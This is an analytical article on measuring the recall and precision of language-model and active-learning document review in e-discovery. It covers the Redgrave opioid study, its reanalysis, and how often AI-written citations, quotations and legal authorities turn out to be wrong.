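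The choice of documents to sample from also affects what the check measures. Ahmadia and colleagues would sample from all reviewed documents, which leaves out anything that search terms removed beforehand. Grossman and Cormack include those documents too, so they measure end-to-end recall, which is what matters to the requesting party. In a language-model review, the sample should also cover files that were too large for the model and documents that returned errors, because these are among the most likely places for responsive documents to be missed.

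For language-model review, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing the prompt on about 1,000 random documents before the full run. In most cases, they also recommend checking the results again at the end, because the collection and the lawyers' understanding of the case may have changed since the test.

### Stopping when the estimate looks good

Even a sound sample can mislead if the team checks it repeatedly and stops when the result is satisfactory. In active learning, a team may label a random sample at the start and then, after each batch, calculate what share of the sample's responsive documents have come up for review. This share is an estimate of recall, and the team stops the first time it reaches the target. Lewis and colleagues show that true recall at that point is, on average, below the target. The estimate fluctuates around the true value, so a team that checks repeatedly is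 more likely to stop when the estimate is too high.

Their example is a large collection in which every document is responsive. The target is 50% recall and the sample has ten documents, so the team stops when it reaches the fifth. On average, the fifth of ten randomly placed documents lies 5/11 of the way through the collection, which gives an average recall of 45%. With a sample of 100, the average would be 49.5%. The average shortfall is small in a sample of reasonable size, but any one review may fall well short, because stopping exactly at the target leaves no allowance for sampling error.

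Lewis and colleagues solve this by deciding in advance how many of the sample's responsive documents the review must find before it stops. The table shows that number for a team that wants 95% confidence of at least 80% recall. The last column gives the average total sample size needed at 2% richness.

| Responsive documents in the sample | Number that must come up | Share | Total sample at 2% richness |
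|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 700 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 2,500 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 7,900 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 22,850 |

The smallest sample takes little work to label, but the review must find all 14 documents in it before it can stop, so one labelling mistake could keep the team reading far longer than necessary. The review will also usually find well over 80% of the responsive documents, and the last few take the most work to find. Lewis and colleagues found that a larger sample lowers the total cost in almost all the situations they studied.

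Repeated tests of the discard set cause a similar problem. Some teams sample the unread documents and stop if none is responsive. Otherwise, the team adds the sample to the training set, continues the review and tests again. Suppose elusion stays at 1%. A sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of including no responsive documents, but the chance that at least one of five such samples includes none is about 22%. A team that stopped after such a sample would report 95% confidence, although its procedure did not provide that level.

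Even when a language model labels the whole collection in one run, the same bias arises if lawyers test successive versions of the instructions on the same sample and keep the first that passes. Under Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's rule, a team can use the labels from a failed check to improve the next version but not to certify it. Even knowing only that a version failed gives the team information about the sample. After each correction, the team needs newly labelled documents or a procedure for repeated testing that it set in advance.

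### Whether missed documents add anything new

All these methods count documents, but the requesting party wants information, and the missed documents may only repeat information already in the production. Roitblat (2020), in *Is there something I'm missing?*, argues that a reasonable search can miss many documents without missing any topics. Roitblat, then at the email security company Mimecast, tested this using 1,676 social media posts that expressed prejudice as the relevant documents. A statistical method identified 100 topics from the words in the posts, and Roitblat assigned each post to the topic it matched best.

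A classifier then found 81% of the relevant posts, and these covered all 100 topics. The 318 missed posts covered 93 of the same topics. The found posts included examples used to train the classifier, which Roitblat had drawn at random from all the relevant posts, so broad coverage was to be expected. But a simulation of active learning, which did not choose its training posts at random, also covered every topic at 81% recall.

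The result is plausible for topics that many documents discuss. If a review has an independent 19% chance of missing each document, the chance that it misses all five documents on a topic is about 0.02%. That chance rises to 3.6% for a topic with two documents and 19% for a topic with one, so the argument is least reassuring for a fact recorded in a single document.

A language model's errors are not independent, because one gap in the instructions can affect every document. If the model missed all forty emails about "the usual arrangement", finding the other documents about pricing would not make up for the omission.

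The produced documents can also cover a topic without revealing a key fact. Hundreds of produced emails might discuss prices while the only one that records the agreement with a competitor is in the discard set. In Roitblat's terms the review would have missed nothing, but the plaintiff could lose the case. Short posts about prejudice are a poor test of this risk, since no single post had to prove anything. Roitblat concedes that the study has "not proved there are no unicorns" among missed documents and claims only that finding one is unlikely.

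Grossman and Cormack suggest that perhaps 70% or more of the documents responsive to a typical request are similar to one another and may be of marginal importance, while a smaller number may be unlike the rest but very important. Roitblat's argument is a good reason not to spend heavily on finding more of the similar documents. But Grossman and Cormack consider a review deficient if it systematically leaves out the unusual ones, regardless of its recall.

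Random sampling is unlikely to find one such document among hundreds of thousands, so they recommend searching for it directly. Lawyers should read the responsive documents in the discard sample and ask whether they belong to a category the review has overlooked. In the low-richness example, each of the ten responsive documents in the sample stands for about 330 discarded documents. Lawyers should also search the discard set for the kinds of evidence they would expect, such as messages between the sales manager and the competitor around the dates of the price increases.

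## Measured recall and error rates

Human reviewers miss many responsive documents, although lawyers long treated a complete human reading as the best possible review. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) studied results from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a public search experiment that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsors. Law students and lawyers from document-review companies labelled samples from a collection of 569,034 emails, and Grossman and Cormack estimated how well these reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

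These reviewers would have missed 20% to 75% of the relevant documents, depending on the request. Two teams that used software and read only a small part of the collection did better overall. One of those teams came from Cormack's university, so the authors had a stake in the result.

### How often reviewers disagree

Some of these misses are differences of opinion. Researchers measure disagreement with overlap, also called the Jaccard index. It is the number of documents that both reviewers label responsive, divided by the number that at least one reviewer labels responsive. If one reviewer picks four documents and another picks three, with two in common, they have picked five different documents in total and the overlap is two out of five, or 40%.

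Overlap determines the score one reviewer would get if the other's labels served as the reference coding:

F1 = 2 × overlap ÷ (1 + overlap)

An overlap of 40% gives an F1 score of 0.57, even if both reviewers were careful and neither is plainly wrong.

In an earlier TREC experiment, Ellen Voorhees compared three assessors' labels on 13,435 documents and 49 search topics. The labels of each pair of assessors overlapped by 42% to 49%. Grossman and Cormack count these overlaps among the highest reported, perhaps because the assessors were experts. Voorhees concluded that the practical limit for search software was about 65% recall at 65% precision, because people agree only to that extent.

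Legal reviewers can disagree widely about how to label the same documents. Cormack and Grossman cite a 2010 study in which two new teams relabelled documents from a Justice Department merger investigation. Each team's labels overlapped with the original reviewers' by only about 16%, equivalent to an F1 score of about 0.28. Individual reviewers can also be inconsistent. When a state archivist labelled the same records twice, the two sets of labels overlapped by 60% to 81%, depending on the category, equivalent to F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.89.

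Reviewers who share a clear understanding of a case can agree more often than Voorhees's 65%, so that figure is not a fixed upper limit. But if a model has 85% recall against one expert's labels, the expert may have wrongly marked some of the missed 15% as relevant.

### Tests on GPT-4 and GPT-4o

In 2024 *Beyond the Bar* reported 96% recall and 60% precision for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, used without tuning to the matter. It showed that a model could find nearly all the responsive documents from written instructions, although two in five of the documents it selected were not responsive. Staff of Relativity and the consultancy Redgrave Data wrote the paper, so the figures are partly a vendor's own. Both models are far behind those in use in December 2026, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

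Keeling and colleagues tested aiR with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. On the 1,600 control documents, it had 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision when borderline documents were counted as non-responsive. Its labels overlapped with the reference coding by 73%, far more than the professional reviewers' labels did in the merger investigation.

However, high precision was easier to reach in this test because about 35% of the control documents were responsive, much more than in most collections. The two lawyers who set the reference coding each read half the documents, so only one lawyer judged each document. They were told not to defer to aiR's predictions or the original labels, which is a weaker safeguard than hiding both. The article concludes that aiR found responsive documents about as well as the original reviewers and made fewer false positives, but it gives no recall or precision for those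 reviewers.

Results were more mixed when aiR tagged documents by issue. Its tags differed from the original reviewers' tags on 380 of the 1,600 documents. The lawyers who settled the conflicts sided entirely with aiR on 167 of these documents and entirely with the reviewers on 126. On the other 87, they sided with aiR on some tags and with the reviewers on others.

The article gives detailed counts for three of the ten issues, enough to score both aiR and the original reviewers. The lawyers examined only the tags on which aiR and the reviewers disagreed, so the table treats all other tags as correct.

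| Issue | aiR recall | aiR precision | Reviewers' recall | Reviewers' precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (documents from 2023 only) | 100% (17 of 17) | 18% (17 of 93) | 88% (15 of 17) | 56% (15 of 27) |
| 3 | 89% (64 of 72) | 64% (64 of 100) | 83% (60 of 72) | 67% (60 of 90) |
| 8 | 82% (50 of 61) | 100% (50 of 50) | 95% (58 of 61) | 57% (58 of 101) |

Three of these percentages differ from the published ones. The article gives aiR's recall on issue 3 as 64% and its precision as 88%, but the two figures appear to be swapped. It also gives recall on issue 8 as 75%, which does not match the article's own counts.

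aiR's precision varied widely, from 18% on an issue that depended on dates it could not see to 100% on another. The reviewers were more even, but on each of the three issues at least a third of their tags were wrong. The authors chose these issues as examples, so the other seven may look different. For the workpapers there is no recall figure at all, because the team gave up on aiR after trying it on about fifty of them.

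### The Redgrave comparison

Redgrave's opioid test was much larger. Four of the firm's lawyers, including Robert Keeling and Ray Mangum, reported it in the June 2026 working paper *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*. They ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents, one with aiR and one with 24 first-level reviewers using Relativity's active-learning tool.

The documents came from the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. They include emails, memos, presentations, sales reports and budgets, according to UCSF's *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker* (2022). A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that the company had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so a memo about opioid sales could be non-responsive.

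Cimplifi, a legal services company, supplied the human team and describes its role in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). The reviewers worked under Redgrave's supervision and did not know they were part of a study, so they had no reason to treat the work differently from work for a paying client. The expert labelled the random sample of 1,000 documents, 73 of them responsive, without seeing the results of either review.

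The table reconstructs the counts in that sample from the published percentages. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | aiR | Active learning with 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents labelled responsive | 224 | 120 |
| Responsive documents found | 64 of 73 | 47 of 73 |
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
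| Elusion | 1.2% (9 of 776) | 3.0% (26 of 880) |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The two recall intervals do not overlap, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the gap. aiR found 17 more responsive documents than the team, but it also selected 87 more non-responsive ones, about five for each extra responsive document. Across the whole collection, aiR would have selected about 10,100 documents and the team about 5,400.

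Neither Keeling's summary of the study nor Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis names the model aiR was running. Because aiR has used several OpenAI models over time, these figures describe the product in the first half of 2026 and cannot be attributed to a particular model.

Precision tends to fall when responsive documents are rare, as Keeling also points out, so the low precision does not mean that aiR had become worse since the earlier test. That test had much higher richness, and its 84.7% precision excluded borderline documents. At the opioid sample's richness of 7.3%, the same error rates would have produced a precision of about 45%, or about 17% with borderline documents included.

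Cormack and Grossman are sceptical of this explanation. In TREC 2009, between 0.3% and 1.5% of the documents were responsive to each request, yet the software-assisted teams had a precision of roughly 70% to 90%. Those teams must have wrongly selected only a tiny share of the non-responsive documents, whereas aiR wrongly selected 17%. Richness still affects precision if the error rate stays the same. aiR's precision would have been about 56% at 20% richness and about 9% at 2%. A company that let aiR make the final decision in a collection with 2% richness would hand over about ten non-responsive documents for every responsive one.

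### The 98% saving in hours

Relativity promotes the study on its download page, *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, with the claim that aiR can cut review hours by 98%. eDiscovery Today's *5 Lessons from an Independent Study of aiR for Review* (2026) repeated the figure and disclosed that Relativity sponsors the site. The arithmetic is correct, since 18 hours is 1.6% of 1,123. But the two totals cover different amounts of work, because the human team had read every document it selected and nobody had read the documents aiR selected.

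Keeling writes that aiR's broader selection would send more documents on for possible human review. At the 40 to 70 documents an hour that McQuillen and McCann estimate, reading 10,100 documents would take another 144 to 252 hours. Including that time, aiR would still save 76% to 86% of the human team's hours.

The first-level reviewers would also reject some responsive documents. Cormack and Grossman calculate that if these reviewers had decided which of aiR's selections to produce, recall would have fallen from 88% to 59.5%. The study therefore does not show that a party can achieve 88% recall while using such reviewers to check the selections. To keep recall at 88%, the party would have to use more expert lawyers for the check or produce the selections without it, in which case about seven in ten of the documents produced would be non-responsive.

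People outside the vendor can't easily work out the price. When Cormack and Grossman asked Relativity how much use a subscription covers and what it charges beyond that, the company declined to give figures. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) provides some evidence on prices in general. Of the 23 respondents who gave per-document prices for both language-model review and on-site lawyers between August and November 2026, 18 put the model in a lower price band.

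### Why the team's own check reported 100%

The human team had checked its work by sampling the documents it had set aside. Cameron reports that this check indicated the team had found 100% of the responsive documents. The expert's sample indicated that it had found 64%.

The reviewers had read and rejected most of the missed documents, so a check of the unread documents could not find them. Active learning had selected 34,409 documents for review before the reviewers stopped, leaving 10,595 unread. Cormack and Grossman report that the reviewers had read 97.2% of the documents the expert judged responsive, or about 71 of the 73 in the sample, so the software failed to bring up only about two. The reviewers accepted 47 of the 71 and rejected about 24.

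A standard check at the end of active learning samples the unread documents. Very few of those were responsive, so a sample could easily contain none. The check left out the documents that reviewers had read and rejected, so it could not detect any they had rejected by mistake. The expert's sample suggests that about 4% of the rejected documents were responsive, compared with about 1% of the unread ones.

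The classifier also retrained on the reviewers' mistaken rejections, but that seems to have hurt the ranking little, since almost every responsive document still came up for review. Most of the loss in recall came from how the reviewers interpreted the rule.

The team had followed a common procedure, which Cameron says courts accept. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that an inadequate production is more likely when a party checks only an elusion sample. In the opioid review, an independent lawyer would have had to relabel some of the rejected documents to discover the problem.

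### The expert's second look

After the blind review, the expert reread 151 documents that aiR had selected but the expert had labelled non-responsive. This time the expert could see aiR's written reasoning and the passages it had quoted. The expert changed ten to responsive and six to borderline, and kept the original label on the other 135.

Keeling presents the ten as responsive documents that aiR helped a human expert catch. If that is right, the sample contained 83 responsive documents, and the expert had at first missed 12% of them. aiR's recall would rise slightly, to 89% (74 of 83), and its precision to 33%. The human team's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had found. The comparison between the two reviews would change little.

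Alternatively, aiR's fluent explanations, which come with quotations, may have persuaded the expert to choose the wrong labels. No second expert judged whether the new labels were better than the old ones. Cameron makes the stronger claim that the study shows automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily) in real conditions. The study can't establish that either, because someone would also have to determine the right labels to show that the expert was misled.

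The expert may also have changed some of the 16 labels simply by thinking about the 151 difficult documents again. The archivist's two sets of labels overlapped by only 60% to 81%, even without any model's reasoning to read. The expert didn't reread a comparison group of documents without aiR's reasoning, so nobody can tell how many of the changes the reasoning caused.

The expert also did not reread the nine documents that aiR had missed or the 64 on which both had agreed. Any change could therefore only favor aiR, by marking as responsive a document that aiR had already predicted to be responsive. Cameron calls 12% the minimum share that the expert missed, but this holds only if all ten changes were correct.

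Cameron proposes a better experiment. Researchers would show an expert the model's reasoning both on documents the expert had labelled responsive and on those the expert had not, and a more senior expert would independently decide the correct labels. The researchers could also include some reasoning for labels they knew to be wrong. An expert who changed as many labels after reading bad reasoning as after reading good reasoning would be responding to how persuasive the text was.

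### Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis

Redgrave gave its data to Cormack and Grossman, who published their reanalysis in October 2026. Their main objection is that the 88% and the 64% come from different tasks. People made the final decision on every document in the active-learning review (which they call "filtered"), while the software's decisions were final in the aiR review ("unfiltered"). Cormack and Grossman compared the two tools on each task separately.

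| Who makes the final decision | aiR recall | Active-learning tool recall |
|---|---|---|
| First-level reviewers (filtered) | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software (unfiltered) | 88% | 97.2% |

On these figures, aiR is no better than the older tool at either task, but neither comparison is a strong test. In the filtered comparison, no tool could score above about 66%, because the first-level reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert judged responsive.

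The unfiltered figure for active learning is just as uninformative. To reach 97.2% recall, the company would have had to produce all 34,409 documents that the team read, which made up 76% of the collection and were about nine-tenths non-responsive. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that such a review would probably be disproportionate.

The reanalysis explains the 64%. The active-learning software found the documents, but the reviewers then rejected many of them. Some of the same authors had debated this effect before. In 2020 Keeling and three co-authors wrote that review by human lawyers makes a production significantly better than predictive coding alone. *Humans Against the Machines*, by Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, defended that view. Grossman and Cormack replied in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review* that human screening raises precision but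 lowers recall. The opioid data fit their description. The data also weaken their case against aiR, since a tool that can skip human screening and still produce a usable set has an advantage.

### A classifier trained on 2,000 labels

Cormack and Grossman's own classifier is a better test of whether the job needs a language model. They trained it on 2,000 of the first-level reviewers' labels, left out the expert's 1,000 documents, and repeated the process 20 times. No person read the documents it selected. On average, its results were close to aiR's at both of aiR's cut-offs. Unlike aiR, it could also exceed 90% recall if a party was willing to produce more documents.

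The next table compares each set of labels with the expert's. F1 comes from the overlap by the formula given earlier.

| Labels | Overlap with the expert | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First-level reviewers | 32% | 0.49 |
| aiR, with borderline documents and errors counted as responsive | 28% | 0.43 |
| aiR, with those documents excluded | 42% | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on 2,000 documents | 36% | 0.53 |

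The classifier agreed with the expert slightly more than the reviewers who labeled its training data did. This can happen because a classifier learns patterns from many labels, so isolated mistakes tend to cancel out. It would still learn any misunderstanding the reviewers shared.

aiR has both the best and the worst score in the table. Redgrave's headline recall of 88% used the wider cut-off, which agreed with the expert least. At the stricter cut-off aiR agreed with the expert more than the classifier or the human reviewers did, but with lower recall. The sample contained only 73 responsive documents, and Cormack and Grossman consider the remaining differences between aiR and the classifiers too small to matter in practice. The evidence is consistent with aiR being somewhat better than the classifier at the stricter setting, or with no difference at all.

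The software converts the documents to numbers in less than an hour, then trains the classifier and scores the documents in eight seconds on ordinary hardware. The results depend on the quality of the 2,000 labels. Cormack and Grossman also chose how to run the classifier after the Redgrave results were known, so a test on a new matter would be more convincing.

### What the comparison supports

Redgrave does not appear to have published a reply. Its central observation still holds after the reanalysis as a comparison of two complete workflows. A company producing documents would care more about the results of each workflow than about which software deserves the credit. If it had hired this team and used the team's standard process, it would have produced about 64% of the documents the expert considered responsive. If it had produced everything aiR selected, it would have produced about 88%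 of them, along with many more non-responsive documents.

The evidence does not support the claim that a language model beats machine learning. The human team read three-quarters of the collection using one active-learning tool. Cormack and Grossman found that their version of active learning reached the same recall with less reading, and their classifier, trained on 2,000 labels, roughly matched aiR without further human review. In this matter, the first-level reviewers' interpretation of a difficult rule was the weak point, and both a language model and a small classifier could work around it.

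Even the comparison of workflows may not carry over to other cases, because Redgrave tested only one matter, one team and one set of instructions. The lawyer who wrote aiR's instructions may have shared the expert's understanding of the rule more closely than the contract reviewers did. If so, the study partly measured how well the lawyer and the reviewers understood the rule, and a longer briefing might have improved the human team's recall.

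Cormack and Grossman note that the opioid litigation attracted a great deal of press and commentary, so the results may not apply to disputes that nobody has written about. The archive has been public since 2022, and the model may have seen some of the documents, or articles about them, in training. It would have no such background to help it interpret a phrase like "the usual arrangement" in an ordinary company's emails.

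Before these studies, *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (Grossman, Cormack and Baron, 2024) argued that language-model review would remain unproven until researchers tested well-defined, reproducible procedures on benchmarks and lawyers checked the results in each case. Redgrave met part of that standard by sharing its data, which made the reanalysis possible. But its instructions to aiR and how it developed them remain confidential, so other researchers cannot repeat the review.

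### Documents the tests leave out

Recall in these studies covers only the documents that the model could process. That was about 94% of the documents in the 2024 test, and the share can be lower. HaystackID's *Leveraging Hybrid GenAI and TAR Workflows* (2025), a vendor's account of one of its own matters, describes a collection of 891,527 documents. The company excluded 142,915 of them (16%) before the aiR review because they were unreadable, were the wrong file type, or had too little or too much text.

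If the ineligible files were as likely to be responsive as the rest and nobody reviewed them another way, 88% recall on the eligible documents would mean about 74% recall across the whole collection. HaystackID decided that running aiR on all 748,612 eligible documents would cost too much, so it combined aiR with an older classifier.

### Newer models

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) calls e-discovery the one narrow area where a body of evidence supports lawyers' reliance on AI. Most of that evidence concerns classifiers that predate language models. No study on the scale of Redgrave's appears to have tested a named 2026 model on responsiveness review. The closest is a June 2026 test by the vendor DecoverAI, which used only 100 documents.

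Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, particularly with long documents and complicated rules, but the improvement would be hard to detect in a study with one expert. If experts are no more consistent with their own earlier labels than the archivist was, a model with perfect judgment could still score only 0.75 to 0.89 on F1. aiR's result with GPT-4o in the 2024 test already corresponds to 0.84. To measure further improvement, researchers would need several experts to label each document independently and then settle their disagreements without knowing the model's labels.

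## Errors in the text a model writes, and their effect on investigations

Review software that runs on a language model often produces summaries, chronologies and answers to questions about a collection, as well as labels and rationales. Recall and precision measure only the labels. A model can correctly label the sales manager's email as responsive but give a false reason, and a lawyer who trusts that reason may ask a witness the wrong questions. In the opioid test, an expert changed 16 labels after reading such rationales.

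Lawyers check the text a model writes mainly through its citations, meaning the quotations and references that link a statement to a source. A citation can be wrong in four ways.

| Error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The quotation is not in the document | The model quotes the manager as writing "we agreed the price", but the email contains no such words | Search the document for the words |
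| The quotation is real but belongs to another document | The words come from a colleague's email, and the model cites the manager's | Search the cited document for the words |
| The quotation is real but does not support the conclusion | The model cites "the usual arrangement" as proof of a deal with a competitor | Have a person read the document |
| The court decision does not exist | A brief relies on a price-fixing judgment that no court issued | Look up the citation in a database of decisions |

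### What a text search can catch

String matching means searching a document for the exact characters of a quotation. aiR runs this check on every passage it quotes. Because aiR reads one document at a time, the check also stops it from attributing a passage from one email to another. A tool that answers questions about a whole collection draws on many documents at once, so it has to search the document that the answer cites. If it searches the whole collection instead, it will accept a quotation attributed to the wrong document, even if someone else wrote it.

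Requiring quotations to match the source exactly is often too strict, since a stray line break can make the match fail. In *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions about Canadian law, the model Nemotron often joined the opening words of a legal provision to the relevant sub-paragraph and left out the text between them. Both parts were genuine, but a simple search would have treated the joined quotation as a fabrication. *GRACE* therefore matched quotations in stages. It looked for an exact match, then ignored differences in spacing and formatting, then stripped out quotation marks, section notes and closing punctuation. If the quotation still didn't match, it checked whether each fragment occurred separately.

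Accepting quotations joined from separate fragments is reasonable for statutes, because lawyers routinely read an opening clause together with a single sub-paragraph, but it is riskier for emails. Suppose the sales manager wrote, "I would never agree to match their prices." A model could shorten this to "I would … agree to match their prices", and both fragments would pass a check against the email. A team that accepts joined quotations needs a person to read what the model left out.

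Even an exact text match can lead a reviewer to attribute words in an email chain to the wrong person. A reply usually includes the earlier messages, so a search for a sentence that a competitor wrote may also find it in the file containing a manager's reply. String matching can confirm that a file contains certain words, but someone still has to check who wrote them and when.

Asking a second model to check the citations is a poor substitute for a text search. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal passages, some of which cited the wrong page. When a model wrongly accepted a citation, it rated the page as expressly or directly supporting the point in roughly two-thirds of cases. Some passages also contained a quotation, which the model could easily have checked against the page. Among the difficult passages with quotations that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, 92% quoted words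 that were missing from the cited page, so a text search would have caught almost all of these mistakes. The 92% is a share of GPT-5's mistakes and does not measure how often models attach quotations to the wrong source.

### How often quotations fail

The most detailed recent figures come from medicine. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small formatting differences and for an ellipsis. A separate model then judged whether the quotations supported the claim. The table gives the results for four of the models as shares of all the claims each made.

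| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims with at least partial support | Claims with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |

Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 passed the software's check, while 31% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 failed. The check does not distinguish invented quotations from real ones taken from the wrong section, so the study gives no separate rates for the two errors. No other recent test appears to give separate rates for documents in a lawsuit.

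The stronger models rarely misquoted, but their quotations often supported only part of a claim. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 37.1% of its claims. When the researchers looked for better quotations in the sections the model had read, that share rose to 85.1%, so the evidence was usually there, but the model had quoted too little of it. A lawyer given such a partial quotation would have to open the document to confirm the claim.

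Legal files may well be harder. A clinical guideline states its recommendations outright, whereas the meaning of an email like the sales manager's depends on what the writer and recipient already knew.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. In a RAG system, software searches for relevant passages and a model then writes an answer from them. A hallucination here is a claim that the evidence does not support. The best system, which combined GPT-5 with a keyword search, made at least one unsupported claim in 20.1% of its answers on the regulation and 8.3% of those on the code. The worst result was 48.3%, from a system using the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

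The 8.3% may be too low. The same article reports that 16.6% of those answers contained a claim that the evidence contradicted. By the article's definitions, answers with contradicted claims should be a subset of answers with unsupported claims, so their share can't be larger.

The best system's error rates per claim were only 1.5% and 1.2%. The rates per answer are higher because an answer contains many claims, about 18 on average for the regulation. Chronologies have the same problem. If a chronology contained 50 statements, each with an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one was unsupported would be 53%.

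Changing the search method also raised GPT-5's rate on the regulation, from 20% to 36% of answers. Among 142 further questions written by people, those that rested on a false assumption produced especially high rates of unsupported claims. Investigators often ask such questions. For example, "When did the manager agree to the increase?" assumes that there was an agreement, so it is safer to ask first whether the documents show one.

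A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested GPT-4 and legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports that 17% to 33% of responses in the study contained fabricated citations. But *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes the errors as incorrect or misgrounded answers, including citations of real authorities that do not support the point. The range is therefore not a rate of invented cases, and the tools have changed since the study.

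No published study appears to measure how often models' rationales in document review are wrong. Cameron notes that the opioid test scored aiR's labels but not its reasoning. Researchers could measure this by asking lawyers to judge the rationales for a random sample of documents, including correctly labeled ones. Until they do, a review team has no basis for assuming that a tool with 88% recall also gives sound reasons 88% of the time.

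### Invented court decisions

The best-known errors by language models in legal work concern the law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, according to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*.

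Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings by late November 2026. Cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. These figures still mean that 2026 had more cases than all earlier years together. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

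Judges have continued to impose penalties. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes two federal appeals court orders from 2026. In February, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. In June, the Ninth Circuit ordered the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In both cases, the judges wrote that the lawyers might have received lighter penalties had they been more candid. Florida's Supreme Court has also changed its rules so that anyone who signs a filing vouches that the authorities in it exist and are accurately cited, as Matthewman (2026) notes in *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*.

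Anyone can catch an invented court decision by looking it up. The non-profit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, offers software that checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million. But a lookup will not show that a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for, or that a higher court has overturned it.

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, shows that correcting one error can leave another in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the defendants complained of invented quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool without verifying the citations, and the next day filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. String matching would have found nothing wrong with the corrected version, because there were no quotations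 left to match.

Models can help check citations but raise many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent, had 84.4% recall and an F1 score of 55.0%. These figures imply a precision of about 41%, so roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong. All five models tested had trouble with subtler errors.

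Charlotin's database is weak evidence of how well models classify documents. A model that invents a case produces law that nobody gave it, whereas a model in a document review receives the document and chooses from a short list of labels. The database also can't give an error rate, because it covers only cases in which a court discussed the problem, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right. An opponent can expose a fake citation in minutes, but a responsive email in the discard set may never be noticed. A drop in fake citations in court would therefore not be evidence that reviews were missing fewer documents.

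### When the question changes

In an investigation, lawyers look for key documents, put events in order and try to establish what each person knew. Recall is a poor measure of this work because it needs a fixed definition of relevance, and investigators start with a question that they revise as they learn more. In litigation, the document requests supply that definition, even if people disagree about how to apply it.

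Suppose investigators ask which documents show contact between the sales manager and a competitor. The collection contains 200 such documents, and their search finds 180, a recall of 90%. One of those documents shows that the two companies also exchanged prices through a trade association. This makes another 100 documents about the association relevant, and the original search happened to find only 10 of them. Recall for the wider question is 190 out of 300, or 63%, even though the search results haven't changed.

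The earlier random sample doesn't settle the matter either, because the expert labelled it under the old definition. Someone has to relabel it each time the question changes, which soon costs more than rerunning the model.

Investigators can still measure recall for a question once they have decided exactly what it covers. A sensible time is near the end, when they know which facts their conclusions depend on. For example, they could define relevant documents as "any communication about April prices between the manager and anyone outside the company", and then sample the documents they set aside. The figure would apply only to that question, so investigators could not tell from it whether they should have been asking about the association's other members. Recall also counts every document equally, so they cannot use it to judge whether an unseen document would change their account.

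### A chronology with only real citations

Suppose the investigators ask a model for a chronology of the April price rise, and it produces three entries.

| Date | Entry | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | The sales manager tells a colleague about a competitor's price rise | "They're going up 6% in April. Usual arrangement." |
| March 11 | The manager tells the pricing team to raise prices by the same amount | "Put us up 6% from April 1." |
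| March 18 | The competitor announces its price rise to the public | "Our prices will increase by 6% in April." |

All three quotations are exact and come from the documents cited, and the entries describe those documents fairly. Read in order, the entries suggest that the manager knew about the competitor's plans two weeks before the public did, and matched the increase under a standing agreement between the companies.

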